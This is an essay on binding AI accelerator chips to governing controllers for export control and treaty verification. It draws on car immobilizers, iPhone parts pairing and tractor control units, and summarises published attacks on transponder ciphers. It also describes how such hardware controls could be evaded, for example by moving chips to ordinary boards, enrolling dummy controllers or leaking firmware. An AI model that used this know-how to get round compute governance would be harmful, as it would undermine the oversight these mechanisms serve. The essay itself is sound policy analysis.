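# Car immobilizers and parts pairing as precedents for binding AI chips to governing hardware

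## What it means to bind an AI chip to a controller

Binding means making one component of a machine work fully only when a specific other component is present and proves its identity. Carmakers have bound engines to electronic keys since the 1990s. Phone makers bind screens and fingerprint sensors to individual handsets, and farm machinery makers bind replacement electronics to individual tractors. Some AI governance researchers have looked at doing the same to the chips that train and run AI models, so that a chip would work only alongside a second device that enforces rules on its use.

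The chips are accelerators, built for the large parallel calculations of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs for data centres. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022, but the restrictions apply to the sale, and nothing in the chip enforces them afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Larger cases have followed. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for locating chips by cellular radio, cites an October 2026 indictment that alleges the diversion of more than $300 million of Nvidia servers through Malaysia and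 Singapore. It notes that investigators have had to reconstruct such routes from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards.

Cases like these explain the interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features in or around an AI chip that serve a policy aim such as export control. Proposals include a check on which country a chip is in, a cap on how many chips may exchange data at high speed, and a licence that the chip uses up as it computes. The mechanisms could also serve states that agreed to limit the training of powerful models, since each would want some assurance that the other was keeping to the limit.

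Designers can put such a mechanism inside the accelerator, where an owner would find it hardest to remove, but the change would take years. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) allow one to four years to add the changes to all leading accelerator designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, for the older generation to stop being useful for training the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, acknowledges the same delay. Chips already sold would keep running in the meantime, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that some of them are too old to produce a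 signed report of their own state.

Technicians could deploy a device outside the chip sooner, because they could add it to existing machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that would monitor accelerators from outside and that all parties to an agreement would vet. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four include some form of off-chip verification. From here on, "governing controller" means hardware outside the accelerator chip that monitors it or limits what it may do.

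### Inside an eight-accelerator server

The standard machine for heavy AI work is a server with eight accelerators on one shared board, generically called a universal baseboard. Nvidia's version is called HGX 8-GPU in NVIDIA's *Collateral References*. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a specification by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, sets out how data-centre operators should be able to manage such boards. It was written for the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs. According to the specification, the board carries the accelerators, the fast links between them, the switches that connect them to the rest of the server, and its own small management controller. That controller reports temperatures and power draw, and operators use it to load new firmware (the low-level code that runs on the hardware).

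The server around the board has a management controller too. In Nvidia's DGX H100 and H200 machines, it monitors the system's sensors and controls various hardware devices, and administrators reach it through its own network port, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. On the newer DGX B300, administrators send firmware updates for the whole GPU tray through the same controller, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. Because this processor can already monitor the accelerators' power use and update their firmware, someone has probably considered using it to police them.

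The other candidates are the cards that carry data in and out of the server. A network interface controller links the server to the rest of the cluster, and a data-processing unit is a network card with more general-purpose processors on board. In Petrie and Aarne's comparison, a replacement management module would be fairly easy to install and would barely affect performance, but it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A network card carries the traffic between servers, up to 800 gigabits a second on current models, and can encrypt it. But the largest cloud companies have built their own network hardware and would find it costly to replace. Petrie and Aarne also consider a device in a spare expansion slot, set up to read the accelerators' memory.

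### The gap

Suppose a regulator has the management controller in every such server replaced with one that enforces a rule, such as a limit on how long a large training run may last. The accelerators on these boards are socketed modules, so an operator who dislikes the rule can move all eight to another board with an ordinary controller. If they run just as well there, the rule binds only operators who leave the governing controller in place, and evading it doesn't require breaking the controller's encryption or finding a flaw in its code.

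Petrie and Aarne recognise that an attacker may find retrofitted hardware easier to separate from the accelerator than hardware built into it. A smuggler could also divert the accelerators before anyone attaches the controller. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites November 2023 reports of similar rebuilding, in which assembly lines were converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The factories left the chips intact and changed only the hardware around them.

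Today's management standards have the controller verify the accelerator, which does not bind the accelerator to the controller. Under the specification by Blocker and colleagues, the management controller asks the accelerator for its certificate, sends it a challenge, verifies the signed reply and then requests measurements of its firmware. The specification does not require the accelerator to verify the controller, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect the operator against a counterfeit or doctored accelerator. Nvidia's fleet-management service does not bind the chip either. It reports the chip's status through a program that the operator installs and, as Rajaraman and colleagues observe, can also disable or remove.

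Designers could keep an AI chip and its governing controller together in two broad ways, and could use both. The first is to enclose them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the accelerator and a guarantee processor, its version of the controller, in a case that wipes their keys when someone opens it. The case has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and technicians cannot open it for ordinary repairs. The second way is binding, in which the components check each other. O'Gara and colleagues list this as "component pairing" among the countermeasures to rebuilt hardware. Components compare identifiers and do not work in recombined configurations.

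### The parts of a binding

In the eight-accelerator server, a binding would work roughly as follows. At start-up, and again at intervals, each accelerator sends the governing controller a random number. The controller combines the number with a secret key and returns the result, which the accelerator verifies. If the answer is right, the accelerator runs at full speed until the next check. If it is wrong or missing, the accelerator slows drastically or stops. Engineers call this exchange challenge and response. It is more secure than comparing serial numbers, because anyone who can read a serial number can copy it, whereas a recorded answer is useless when each check uses a new random number.

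The enforcing component is the one that withholds function when the check fails. Here it has to be the accelerator. If a switch or power regulator on the board did the withholding, the operator could avoid it by moving the accelerator to another board. An outside company hoping to retrofit chips can build a governing controller and plug it in, but it cannot by itself make an Nvidia chip depend on that controller, because the accelerator's own firmware would have to change. Such chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so Petrie and Aarne expect that firmware changes would need substantial help from the chip designers.

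Enrolment is the authorized step that sets one component to accept another. When a controller or an accelerator fails, the technician who replaces it must enrol the new part. If the operator can enrol any controller at will, the operator can enrol a dummy that approves everything. If only the chipmaker or a regulator can enrol one, a failed controller could leave eight expensive accelerators idle until the authorization comes through. Restricting enrolment also runs against the industry's move toward controllers that are easier to replace. The standard for plug-in management modules, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, exists partly so that operators can replace the module without replacing the motherboard.

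Key scope is the number of devices an attacker can unlock with one leaked secret. If every server has its own key, an attacker who extracts one unlocks eight accelerators. A key shared across a model line unlocks every server of that model, and a key shared across the whole company unlocks everything it has sold. Narrow scope takes more work because someone must generate the keys, record which machine each belongs to and guard the records. Petrie and Aarne raise a related concern about locks that withhold a piece of firmware from the chip. A sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chip designs so that a successful attack on one design works on only a fraction of the chips in use.

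### No working example among accelerators

As far as the public record shows, nobody yet binds accelerators to governing hardware on a large scale. In December 2024 CNAS wrote that no widely deployed technical means existed to stop an unauthorized user from running an AI chip after export. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed twenty mechanisms and classed off-switches embedded in the hardware as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. None of the twenty is a lock between an accelerator and a separate controller on the server board. The nearest is the sealed guarantee processor, which Ansari considers easier to harden physically than scattered security blocks but a single point of failure. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also describes its subject as a set of proposals, from whole-chip kill switches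 to taps on the network between chips.

The newest design, from Rajaraman and colleagues, goes further by putting a radio and an interlock in the accelerator's own package. The interlock would halt computation whenever a short-lived permission lapsed. They chose the package so that the check would never pass through the server's management controller, which suggests they have limited trust in that controller. They have tested the radio timing only in simulation.

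The controls now reaching the market track AI chips rather than bind them to a controller. In late 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would make chipmakers track their advanced processors. A tracked chip still computes if it turns up in the wrong country. The evidence on binding therefore has to come mostly by analogy, from industries that have used it for years.

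### Cars, phones and tractors

An immobilizer keeps a car's engine from starting unless an enrolled electronic key answers correctly. It was meant to stop thieves who had the car but not the key, and owners wanted it to work. They paid a little for it in the price of the car and more when they lost a key, because the replacement had to come from someone with the equipment to enrol it.

Parts pairing is a manufacturer's software link between a serial-numbered part and one device, so that a replacement part works fully only after the manufacturer's software accepts it. Apple's iPhone is the best-known case. Apple has defended the practice as protection against tampered fingerprint and face sensors, poor-quality parts and thieves who strip phones to sell the pieces. But it harmed legitimate owners who lost a feature after a cheap screen repair, and independent shops that could install a genuine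 part but not make it work properly.

Tractor locks restrict the owner more directly. On many modern machines, a replacement electronic control unit does not work until a technician enrols it with the manufacturer's software, and for a long time only dealers had the full version. John Deere and other makers argued that open access would let people defeat emissions controls and safety limits, so farmers were among the people the lock was meant to stop. Farmers also had to pay dealer fees and wait days for repairs at harvest.

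### What to ask of the record

Durability is the first criterion for a lock, and it should be measured against the life of the thing the lock protects. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years or more. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI accelerator at around three years, and they think this helps defenders because each new generation can fix the flaws of the last while attackers have to start again. A lock that attackers broke after five years would be inadequate for a car but might be good enough for a chip.

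A way to defeat a binding matters much less if it stays in a laboratory than if somebody sells it. A circumvention tool is a device or program sold to defeat a binding or to enrol parts without the maker's permission. The second thing to learn from car immobilizers and parts pairing is what kind of trade supplies such tools, how fast it appears and what it charges. Buyers of smuggled accelerators have money to spend on these tools. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia GPUs worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

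The remaining question is whether a lock is politically acceptable to the people it burdens. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might accept governing hardware that adds 1 or 2 per cent to their costs in the ordinary case, about 5 per cent to satisfy regulation, and perhaps 20 per cent if the leadership really wanted it. Disruption may matter more than money. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt work in a cluster of thousands of chips, and a lock that stops honest users soon provokes opposition. Phone and tractor makers already face such opposition from the right-to-repair movement, which has won several laws that give owners and independent shops the parts, tools and software needed for repairs.

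## How cars, phones and tractors check their parts

Before electronic immobilizers, a thief could start many cars by joining two wires to power the starter circuit. Kaspersky's *Will an immobilizer save your car from being stolen?* mentions a 1919 patent for an anti-theft device that sounded an alarm unless the driver connected a set of contacts in the right order. Modern immobilizers block the engine instead of sounding an alarm.

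The European Commission's *Directive 95/56/EC* (1995) made immobilizers compulsory in passenger cars, for new models from January 1997 and for all new cars from October 1998. Designers could either disable at least two circuits that the car needs in order to drive, such as the starter motor and the fuel supply, or lock at least one essential control unit with a code. The code lock is harder to get around, because a thief with a wiring diagram can bridge a cut circuit but can't work out the code from the diagram.

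### From the key to the engine computer

The head of the key contains a transponder, a small radio chip. *Gone in 360 Seconds*, by Verdult, Garcia and Balasch, describes the chip as passive, meaning that it has no battery. When the driver turns the key, a coil near the ignition lock sends out a radio signal at 125 kHz. The signal powers the chip and carries data in both directions, according to *Immobilizer System*, from a Kia workshop manual in Operation CHARM, a free online archive of repair manuals.

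In the simplest designs, the transponder then transmits a fixed code, and the car compares it with the code in its memory. ManualsLib's *Immobilizer Control System*, a Suzuki manual, describes such a system.

Because a thief can copy a fixed code, later systems use challenge and response. Microchip's *Immobilizer Block* describes a current version that uses AES-128, a public encryption standard with a 128-bit key. The car requests the transponder's identification number and compares it with the number on file. If they match, the transponder encrypts a challenge from the car, which can verify the result only because it holds the same secret. Locksmith Ledger's *Transponders and Remotes in 2017* explains that the car's computer does the calculation each authorized key would do and looks for a match, which also identifies which of the owner's keys is in the lock.

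The challenge has to be unpredictable. If a thief can predict a number the car will send, he can borrow the key, record its answer to that number and replay it later. Wouter Bokslag analyzed the electronics of three cars for his master's thesis and found that one engine computer drew its random numbers from the processor's tick counter, which he called a poor source in his talk on the work, *Vehicle immobilization revisited* (Bokslag, 2019).

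Carmakers put the check in different places. On the Kia, the engine computer verifies the key, and the box called the immobilizer only converts radio signals into messages on a wire. Another Operation CHARM manual describes a Lexus in which a separate computer compares the key's code with the registered one and sends the result to the engine computer, which then readies the fuel injection and ignition. On the Volkswagen Golf IV, the immobilizer circuit is in the instrument panel, according to MVW Autotechniek, a Dutch site on car technology.

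When a computer other than the engine computer checks the key, the link between the two also needs protection. If the other computer merely reported that the key was good, a thief could connect a device that sent the same report. In the three cars that Bokslag studied, a Peugeot 207, a Fiat Grande Punto and an Opel Astra H, the engine computer therefore sends its own challenge to the body computer, which also runs things like the electric windows. The body computer returns the right response only after it has verified the key. The Fiat's engine computer also attaches a short proof that it knows the secret, so that a stranger cannot send challenges and collect the responses.

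Bokslag thinks manufacturers split the check in two so they could improve their keys without redesigning their engine computers. The Opels fit his explanation. In an older Corsa the engine computer communicated with the key directly, and in the Astra the body computer answers the engine computer's challenges by imitating an old type of transponder.

In all of these cars, the engine computer enforces the check. Because it also controls the engine, it can stop the car without an outside switch, and the engine cannot run if a thief unplugs it. A thief could instead bring a replacement computer already matched to his own key. The 1995 directive covers that case by requiring that replacing a major component to bypass the immobilizer be "difficult and time consuming".

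The engine computer blocks the engine only at the start of a journey. The directive does not allow an immobilizer to set itself while the key is in the running position, which is sensible because a car that stopped in traffic would be dangerous. UN Regulation 116, reproduced on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes exceptions for emergency vehicles and for engines that drive other machinery, but only while the vehicle is standing still with its parking brake on. Under the same regulation, nobody should be able to override an immobilizer permanently.

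### Enrolling a new key or computer

When the owner of a Golf IV loses a key, a workshop connects its diagnostic computer, removes the old key codes from the car's memory and adds the codes of the new keys. The lost key then no longer starts the car.

When a workshop enrols a Kia key, its equipment writes data specific to the car into the key's transponder, which accepts this data only once. A key from a scrapped Kia therefore cannot be enrolled in another car, even by an honest workshop.

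Replacing a control module in a car's immobilizer system is more complicated than replacing a key. According to the Saab workshop manual on Saab WIS Online, a new module loads its identification number automatically, but it reports a fault until the mechanic locks it to the car by programming it with the car's security code. Replacing the module that handles the key also requires enrolling all the keys again.

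Many cars protect enrolment with a security code of this sort, which can be much weaker than the secret in the key. The Peugeot's code has four characters, each a digit or a capital letter other than I or O, which allows about 1.3 million codes. A mechanic enters the code through the diagnostic socket that the law requires near the driver's seat. A thief who obtained the code could do the same and enrol his own key, without needing to copy the owner's.

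### How long a secret key lasts

The 1995 directive set a low minimum of 50,000 possible codes for an electronic device that unlocks the immobilizer. The device also had to either change its code after each use or make trying every code take at least ten days, for example by allowing no more than 5,000 attempts a day. UN Regulation 116 uses the same figures. UN experts proposed moving immobilizers into a separate regulation without changing the technical requirements, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. That regulation is now No. 162, and a February 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would extend it to driverless vehicles and clarify its rules on digital keys.

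The ten-day rule assumes that a thief stands at the car and tries one code after another, so the car can slow him down. With challenge and response, he can instead send the owner's key a challenge, record the response and search for the secret on his own computer, where the car can't control the speed.

The Digital Signature Transponder, made by Texas Instruments, was in millions of ignition keys and payment tags. The reader sends it a 40-bit challenge and it returns a 24-bit response, according to Machine Design's *Tin foils RFID thieves*. Its key is 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, Bono, Green and colleagues (2005) worked out its secret cipher by observing its responses to chosen inputs.

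The attacker encrypts the recorded challenge with every possible key and keeps the keys that give the recorded response. The response has only 2²⁴ possible values, so about 65,000 of the trillion keys will match by chance. Testing those keys against a second recorded challenge and response eliminates nearly all of them.

*RFID Snoop*, a set of slides on the attack, gives two search speeds. Ordinary software tried 200,000 keys a second and would have needed 31 days on average. A field-programmable gate array, a chip that the buyer can configure for a particular calculation, cost about $200 and tried 16 million keys a second. On average the right key turns up halfway through the search, so the expected time is half the number of keys divided by the speed. For a 40-bit key, that is 2³⁹ divided by 16 million, or about 34,000 seconds (nine and a half hours). The table below gives the times for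 longer keys, calculated the same way, with a column for an attacker who buys a million of the chips for $200 million.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search, one chip | Average search, one million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 9.5 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 billion years | 1,200 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.4 × 10²³ years | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ years |

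Each extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the work of trying every key, and each doubling of computer speed cancels one bit. If the computing speed a given sum buys doubled every two years, an 80-bit key would take eighty years to become as weak as a 40-bit key is today. The attack on the 40-bit key was already cheap while cars that used it were still on the road. The manufacturer couldn't fix those cars with a software update alone, because the cipher was in the chip inside the car key and owners would have needed new car keys.

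These times are upper limits because they assume the attacker has to try every key, and a badly designed cipher gives him a faster method. A flaw in the Fiat's cipher reduced Bokslag's search to about two million steps, and his program found the secret in six seconds on one processor core. The Opel's cipher was older, copied from a 1990s transponder, but it used a 128-bit secret and mixed all of it in thoroughly between outputs. Bokslag couldn't break it, though he said he was not a specialist in breaking ciphers.

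Strong encryption in a car's key does not protect the link between its engine and body computers. Bokslag found the old Opel exchange still used on that link in cars whose keys already used AES, so a thief would probably attack the wiring instead of the key.

The length of a key also doesn't determine how many cars it unlocks. The Kia manual describes data specific to each vehicle, so one leaked secret should unlock only one car, but a flaw in the cipher affects every car that uses it. Bokslag confirmed that all three systems he studied, from cars built around 2009, were still used in new models a decade later.

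### Phone parts

In parts pairing, a phone manufacturer usually puts a serial number or a small chip in the part and programs the phone to check for that particular identifier, according to *Source Code*, a report for a coalition of consumer groups (Rosborough, 2025). Printers that reject unofficial ink cartridges work on a similar principle.

On recent iPhones, the parts with serial numbers include the screen, the battery, the cameras and the sensors for Face ID and Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint logins. A replacement battery may trigger a lasting warning that the phone cannot verify it. A replacement screen can trigger the same warning and disable True Tone, which adjusts the display to the surrounding light. A replacement face or fingerprint sensor may not work for logging in at all. In each case the phone still makes calls and runs apps, so the effect is much milder than a car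 that won't start.

Rosborough stresses that only Apple and its authorized technicians had the software to reset these links, and that independent shops lost customers as a result.

A feature can disappear after a part is replaced for two reasons, and the owner cannot easily tell which applies. The software may reject the part because it came from somewhere else, an identity check that is easiest to justify for a fingerprint sensor. The software may also leave the feature off because it lacks calibration data for the part, even if nobody meant to block it. Factories measure small differences between individual parts and store corrections for them, and a screen without its corrections may look slightly wrong.

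Apple (2024) defines pairing as confirming whether a part is genuine and gathering information about it, and calls this "critical to preserving the privacy, security, and safety of iPhone." In the same announcement, in April 2024, Apple loosened the system. From that autumn, customers and independent shops could fit used genuine parts to selected models and get the full function of the original factory calibration. The phone would calibrate the part after installation, and future iPhones would support used face and fingerprint sensors.

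Apple also stopped requiring customers to give the phone's serial number when they order parts from its self-service store, unless the repair replaces the logic board, the phone's main circuit board. The serial number had let Apple know which phone each part was for before it shipped. Keeping the requirement for logic boards makes sense if the phone's identity is, in effect, attached to that board.

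The change shows that a phone can accept a secondhand screen without Apple choosing the screen in advance. Apple made the change only after years of complaints, and critics could take it as proof that the earlier restrictions were unnecessary. But Apple said its teams had spent two years making reuse possible, and on-device calibration may well have required real engineering work.

At the same time, Apple extended Activation Lock, its theft lock, to parts. The lock prevents anyone from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone. If a phone under repair detects that a supported part came from a device with Activation Lock or Lost Mode on, it now restricts calibration for that part. This makes a stolen phone worth less to a thief who strips it for parts.

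I think of this as a change in the default, from refusing every unapproved part to accepting any genuine part that nobody has reported missing. The new approach blocks far fewer legitimate repairs, but it depends on up-to-date records of which phones are locked. A shop that buys a used screen may find out only after fitting it that the donor phone was stolen.

### Tractor control units

A modern tractor has many electronic control units, small computers that run the engine and other systems. When a sensor or another component fails, the control unit stores a fault code. Depending on the fault, the firmware may also put the tractor into limp mode, in which it runs with reduced function until someone deals with the problem. This is common with emissions faults, where the engine cuts power to push the operator to get the fault repaired, a practice technicians call inducement.

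Replacing a broken sensor does not always complete the repair. The technician may also have to clear the error code, run a test or recalibrate the system, and each can require the manufacturer's software. A tractor with a new control unit won't work properly until the technician loads a file, which only people with the right tool can do, so the file serves as an authorization as well as a program.

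John Deere's tool, Service ADVISOR, came in two versions for years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that Deere gave the full version only to its authorized dealers, according to a summary by the American law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Farmers and independent mechanics could buy a customer version without control-unit programming, full diagnostic access or Deere's troubleshooting database.

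An immobilizer stops a car from starting when the key fails a cryptographic test. The tractor restriction instead lies mainly in who can get the software that finishes the repair. An unauthorized user with a copy of the full tool could presumably use it on every machine it supports, while a thief with one car's secret can start only that car. This creates a strong incentive to make and sell unofficial versions of the tool.

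Deere settled the case in July 2026 and must now offer owners and independent shops the same capabilities as its dealers on fair and reasonable terms. The capabilities listed in the settlement show how much the full tool controlled. They include viewing and clearing fault codes, programming control units, performing calibrations, replacing engines, overriding inducement and running diagnostics without an internet connection.

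Other industries have copied the arrangement, and some manufacturers charge for access to the tools. GE sells its SmartHQ service for kitchen appliances to professional technicians, who in 2025 paid $600 a year for the software and $199 for a module that plugs into the appliance. Rosborough cites reports of refrigerators that need the service after someone replaces the ice maker. Any professional technician can pay for the service and enrol parts, but an owner with one broken refrigerator would pay more for it than many repairs cost.

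### The three locks compared

| | Car immobilizer | Phone parts (iPhone) | Tractor control units (Deere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side refuses | The engine computer, which withholds the engine | The phone's software, which withholds a feature of the part | The unprogrammed control unit; after a fault, often the engine's control unit |
| What a refusal costs | The car does not start | A warning, a lost display feature, or no face or fingerprint login | Reduced power or a stopped machine, sometimes during harvest |
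| Who may enrol | Dealers, and workshops or locksmiths with the right equipment and codes | Apple and its technicians at first; since late 2024 also other repairers, for genuine parts on supported models | Dealers; under the 2026 settlement also owners and independent shops |
| Whether it needs an online server | Not to start the car; for enrolment it varies by maker | Not in daily use; probably for enrolment, to identify stolen parts | Not to run; the settlement requires offline diagnostics |
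| Key scope | One car for a leaked secret; every car with the same cipher for a design flaw | One phone for each link; Apple's enrolment software covers the range | Potentially every machine that the full tool supports |
| If the server or company disappears | Enrolled keys keep working; new keys and computers need surviving codes and tools | The phone keeps working; later repairs may lose features | The tractor runs until it needs a repair that requires the tool |

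Most of the answers in the last row are reassuring in the short term, because all three machines store what they need for daily use and would keep working if the manufacturer closed. Problems start when a part needs replacing. Saab's cars kept running after the company went bankrupt in 2011, but an owner who needs a new module in the immobilizer system still needs the car's security code and equipment that can program the module. Both originally came from Saab, which no longer makes cars.

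Makers could reduce the risk of a server shutting down while people still need it by keeping everything required for enrolment inside the machine, as Peugeot more or less did with its four-character code. But this also puts the secret within reach of anyone who can get at the machine, and Peugeot's code was short enough for a $200 chip to try every possibility in under a tenth of a second. A company that keeps the secret on its own server can make it as long as it likes and can refuse suspicious requests, but somebody has to keep the server running for as long as people want to repair the machine.

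## Laboratory attacks on the locks

By 2015 carmakers relied mainly on four families of transponder chip, and researchers had broken the cipher in every one. The four were DST, KeeLoq, Hitag2 and Megamos Crypto, according to a 2015 article in ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. Verdult wrote in his doctoral thesis, *The (in)security of proprietary cryptography* (2015), that almost all cars recently sold in Europe used either Hitag2 or Megamos Crypto.

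The chipmakers had kept all four ciphers secret, so an attacker had to work out the cipher and then recover the secret key of a particular car. Working out a cipher usually takes far more skill than recovering a key, but it only has to be done once.

### The 40-bit key

Bono and colleagues worked out the cipher in DST40, the 40-bit Texas Instruments transponder, starting from a rough diagram that a Texas Instruments engineer had published. The diagram left out most of the logic and was wrong in places. They filled the gaps from the transponder's responses alone, without opening a chip, and they avoided the company's software because its licence prohibited reverse engineering. They wanted partly to find out how little an attacker needed.

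One $200 board took just under 11 hours to find the key of a payment tag. The group wired sixteen boards together for less than $3,500 and cut the time to under an hour. Texas Instruments sent them five transponders as a test, and they recovered all five keys in under two hours. They had some luck, because somebody seemed to have typed those keys by hand in hexadecimal, using only the digits 0 to 9 and not the letters A to F.

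Once the researchers had a transponder's secret key, a small computer with an antenna could answer in its place. They used this method to imitate their own payment tag and buy petrol several times in one day, and to start a 2005 Ford Escape with a metal copy of its key that had no chip. An attacker would need two responses from the owner's key, which a radio reader can collect in a quarter of a second. In their trials, this worked from several inches away with the key in somebody's pocket.

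In a 1996 conference paper, Texas Instruments engineers described a design meant to withstand a search through every possible key, even by an attacker who knew the cipher. Its 40-bit key was probably too short for that from the start. Assuming, as before, that computing speed doubles every two years, the search that took under an hour in 2005 would have taken less than a day in 1996 on equipment of the same price.

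### Hitag2: from two days to six minutes

Bono and colleagues also warned in 2005 that Hitag2, with its 48-bit key, was only marginally better than a 40-bit system. The eight extra bits make the search 256 times larger, but a determined attacker can offset that by using more chips. Carmakers kept fitting Hitag2, and by 2012 at least 34 makes had used it in more than 200 models.

An anonymous author published the Hitag2 cipher in 2007. In 2009 a published attack recovered a key with two days of computing, and another group soon cut this to under seven hours. In 2011 a cluster of configurable chips did it in under two hours. In 2012 Verdult and colleagues needed less than six minutes, using a $200 radio board and an ordinary laptop. That is nearly 500 times faster than the 2009 attack, and most of the gain came from studying the cipher, with very little from better computers.

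Two faults in the cipher mattered most. It has an internal state of 48 bits but mixes in only 32 bits of random data for each session, so 16 bits of information about the key carry over from one session to the next. Also, about a quarter of the time, an output bit depends on only 34 of the 48 state bits. An attacker who collects enough sessions can discard most wrong keys early, which reduces the work to about 2³⁵ steps, roughly 1/8,000 as many as trying every key.

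The six-minute attack uses data from the car alone, collected during about one minute of failed attempts to start it. But the cars that Verdult and colleagues tested respond only to transponders on a stored list, so the attacker must first pick up a valid identification number from the owner's key. The attacker also needs the transponder's password. With both, the researchers started all of the more than 20 cars they tried, including some lent by friends and colleagues.

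The carmakers introduced some of the worst faults themselves. At least half of the cars used a default or predictable password. In most cars from one French maker, the secret key was readable, so an attacker did not need to break the cipher. One French car produced supposedly random 32-bit numbers in which 24 bits were always zero, leaving 256 possible values. In recent models of one Korean make, half of the 48 key bits were always the same. Many car keys also held vehicle-specific information that the car could have used as an extra check, but none of the tested cars did.

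### Megamos Crypto and the injunction

Megamos Crypto, with its 96-bit key, was much stronger on paper. Its Swiss manufacturer, EM Microelectronic-Marin, claimed to have sold more than 100 million immobilizer chips, including Megamos chips. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015), Verdult, Garcia and Ege found that the cipher's internal state had only 56 bits. An attacker who knows the state can work back to the key, so the key's other 40 bits add very little security.

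Even so, a direct attack on the cipher needs a 12-terabyte table and so many look-ups that Verdult and colleagues thought it would be difficult on consumer hardware. They had much more success exploiting two faults in how carmakers had set up the chips.

Many chips in use were unlocked, or locked with a publicly available default code. An attacker could overwrite the secret key on these chips in six 16-bit pieces and so test each piece separately. Six pieces with 65,536 possible values each take about 393,000 attempts, whereas a whole 96-bit key has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values. A refinement halved the number of attempts, and the attack took 30 minutes. The attacker needed access to both the car and its key, as a parking valet or car-rental customer might have.

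The researchers then noticed that many of the keys they had recovered began with 32 zeros. The carmakers had apparently used only 64 of the 96 bits, probably to stay compatible with older immobilizers. A laptop could find such a key in a few minutes using a large table prepared in advance.

The group told the manufacturer in November 2012, and USENIX accepted the paper for its August 2013 conference. On 25 June 2013 the High Court in London granted Volkswagen an interim injunction against publishing the technical contents. The researchers had worked out the cipher from the software of the Tango Programmer, a commercial key-programming device, and the judge doubted that the device's makers had obtained the cipher lawfully. He weighed academic free speech against the security of millions of cars and gave priority to security for the time being.

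Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) responded with a short notice containing a cryptographic hash of the paper, which would later let them prove what they had written and when. That August they gave a talk on the background to the work but left out its technical core. They did not present the full paper until 12 August 2015.

The two-year delay in publication seems to have added little security. Anyone with the Tango Programmer and enough patience could have extracted the same cipher in that time. The makers already had the details and, as the researchers understood it, had acted on the two set-up faults. The injunction also delayed useful advice to owners, who could protect some of these keys themselves by locking the chip's memory with a compatible reader. The argument for the delay is that many affected cars had faults that no owner could fix, and a published cipher saves a thief the hardest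 part of the work.

### One secret for many locks

In the attacks on Hitag2 and Megamos Crypto, each recovered key worked for one car. Attacks on KeeLoq, a cipher for remote controls that open cars and garage doors, went further. According to Verdult, mathematicians first cut the effort of finding a key from 2⁵² steps to about 2⁴⁴·⁵, which is still a lot of computing. Other researchers then attacked the hardware and recovered the master key from which the individual keys are derived. With it, an attacker could clone a remote after intercepting a few of its signals.

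Verdult describes a similar weakness in a German electronic door lock, in which a secret shared across the whole installation could be extracted from a single electronic key.

Verdult makes a good case that secrecy kept outside experts from finding the mistakes in these ciphers in time. But a secretly designed cipher can still be strong, as his discussion of Skipjack shows. The US National Security Agency kept this 80-bit cipher classified until 1998, and analysts have attacked it since then without finding a practical break. Its designers were highly skilled and could review each other's work. The chipmakers' customers had no way of knowing whether their ciphers had been designed and reviewed as well.

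### DST80: a good key made badly

In 2008, Texas Instruments released a replacement for DST40 called DST80, whose 80-bit key is far too long to find by brute force. *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* (2020), by Lennert Wouters and others, shows how Toyota, Kia, Hyundai and Tesla still ended up with weak locks.

The researchers needed to know how each carmaker chose its keys. That information was in the immobilizer units' firmware, which the chip protected against reading. They used voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the chip's power supply, to make the protection fail, and then copied the firmware. This takes laboratory equipment and skill, but an attacker has to do it only once for each design.

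TechSpot's *Immobilizer security flaw leaves millions of Toyota, Hyundai, and Kia cars vulnerable* reports that Toyota derived the secret key from the serial number. The transponder sends that number to anyone who asks, so the key was not really secret. Kia and Hyundai used only 24 bits of random data, which gives about 16.8 million possible keys. At the speed that Bono and colleagues reached with DST40, one board would try them all in roughly a second. Verdult and colleagues had found the same number of varying bits eight years earlier in the unnamed Korean make.

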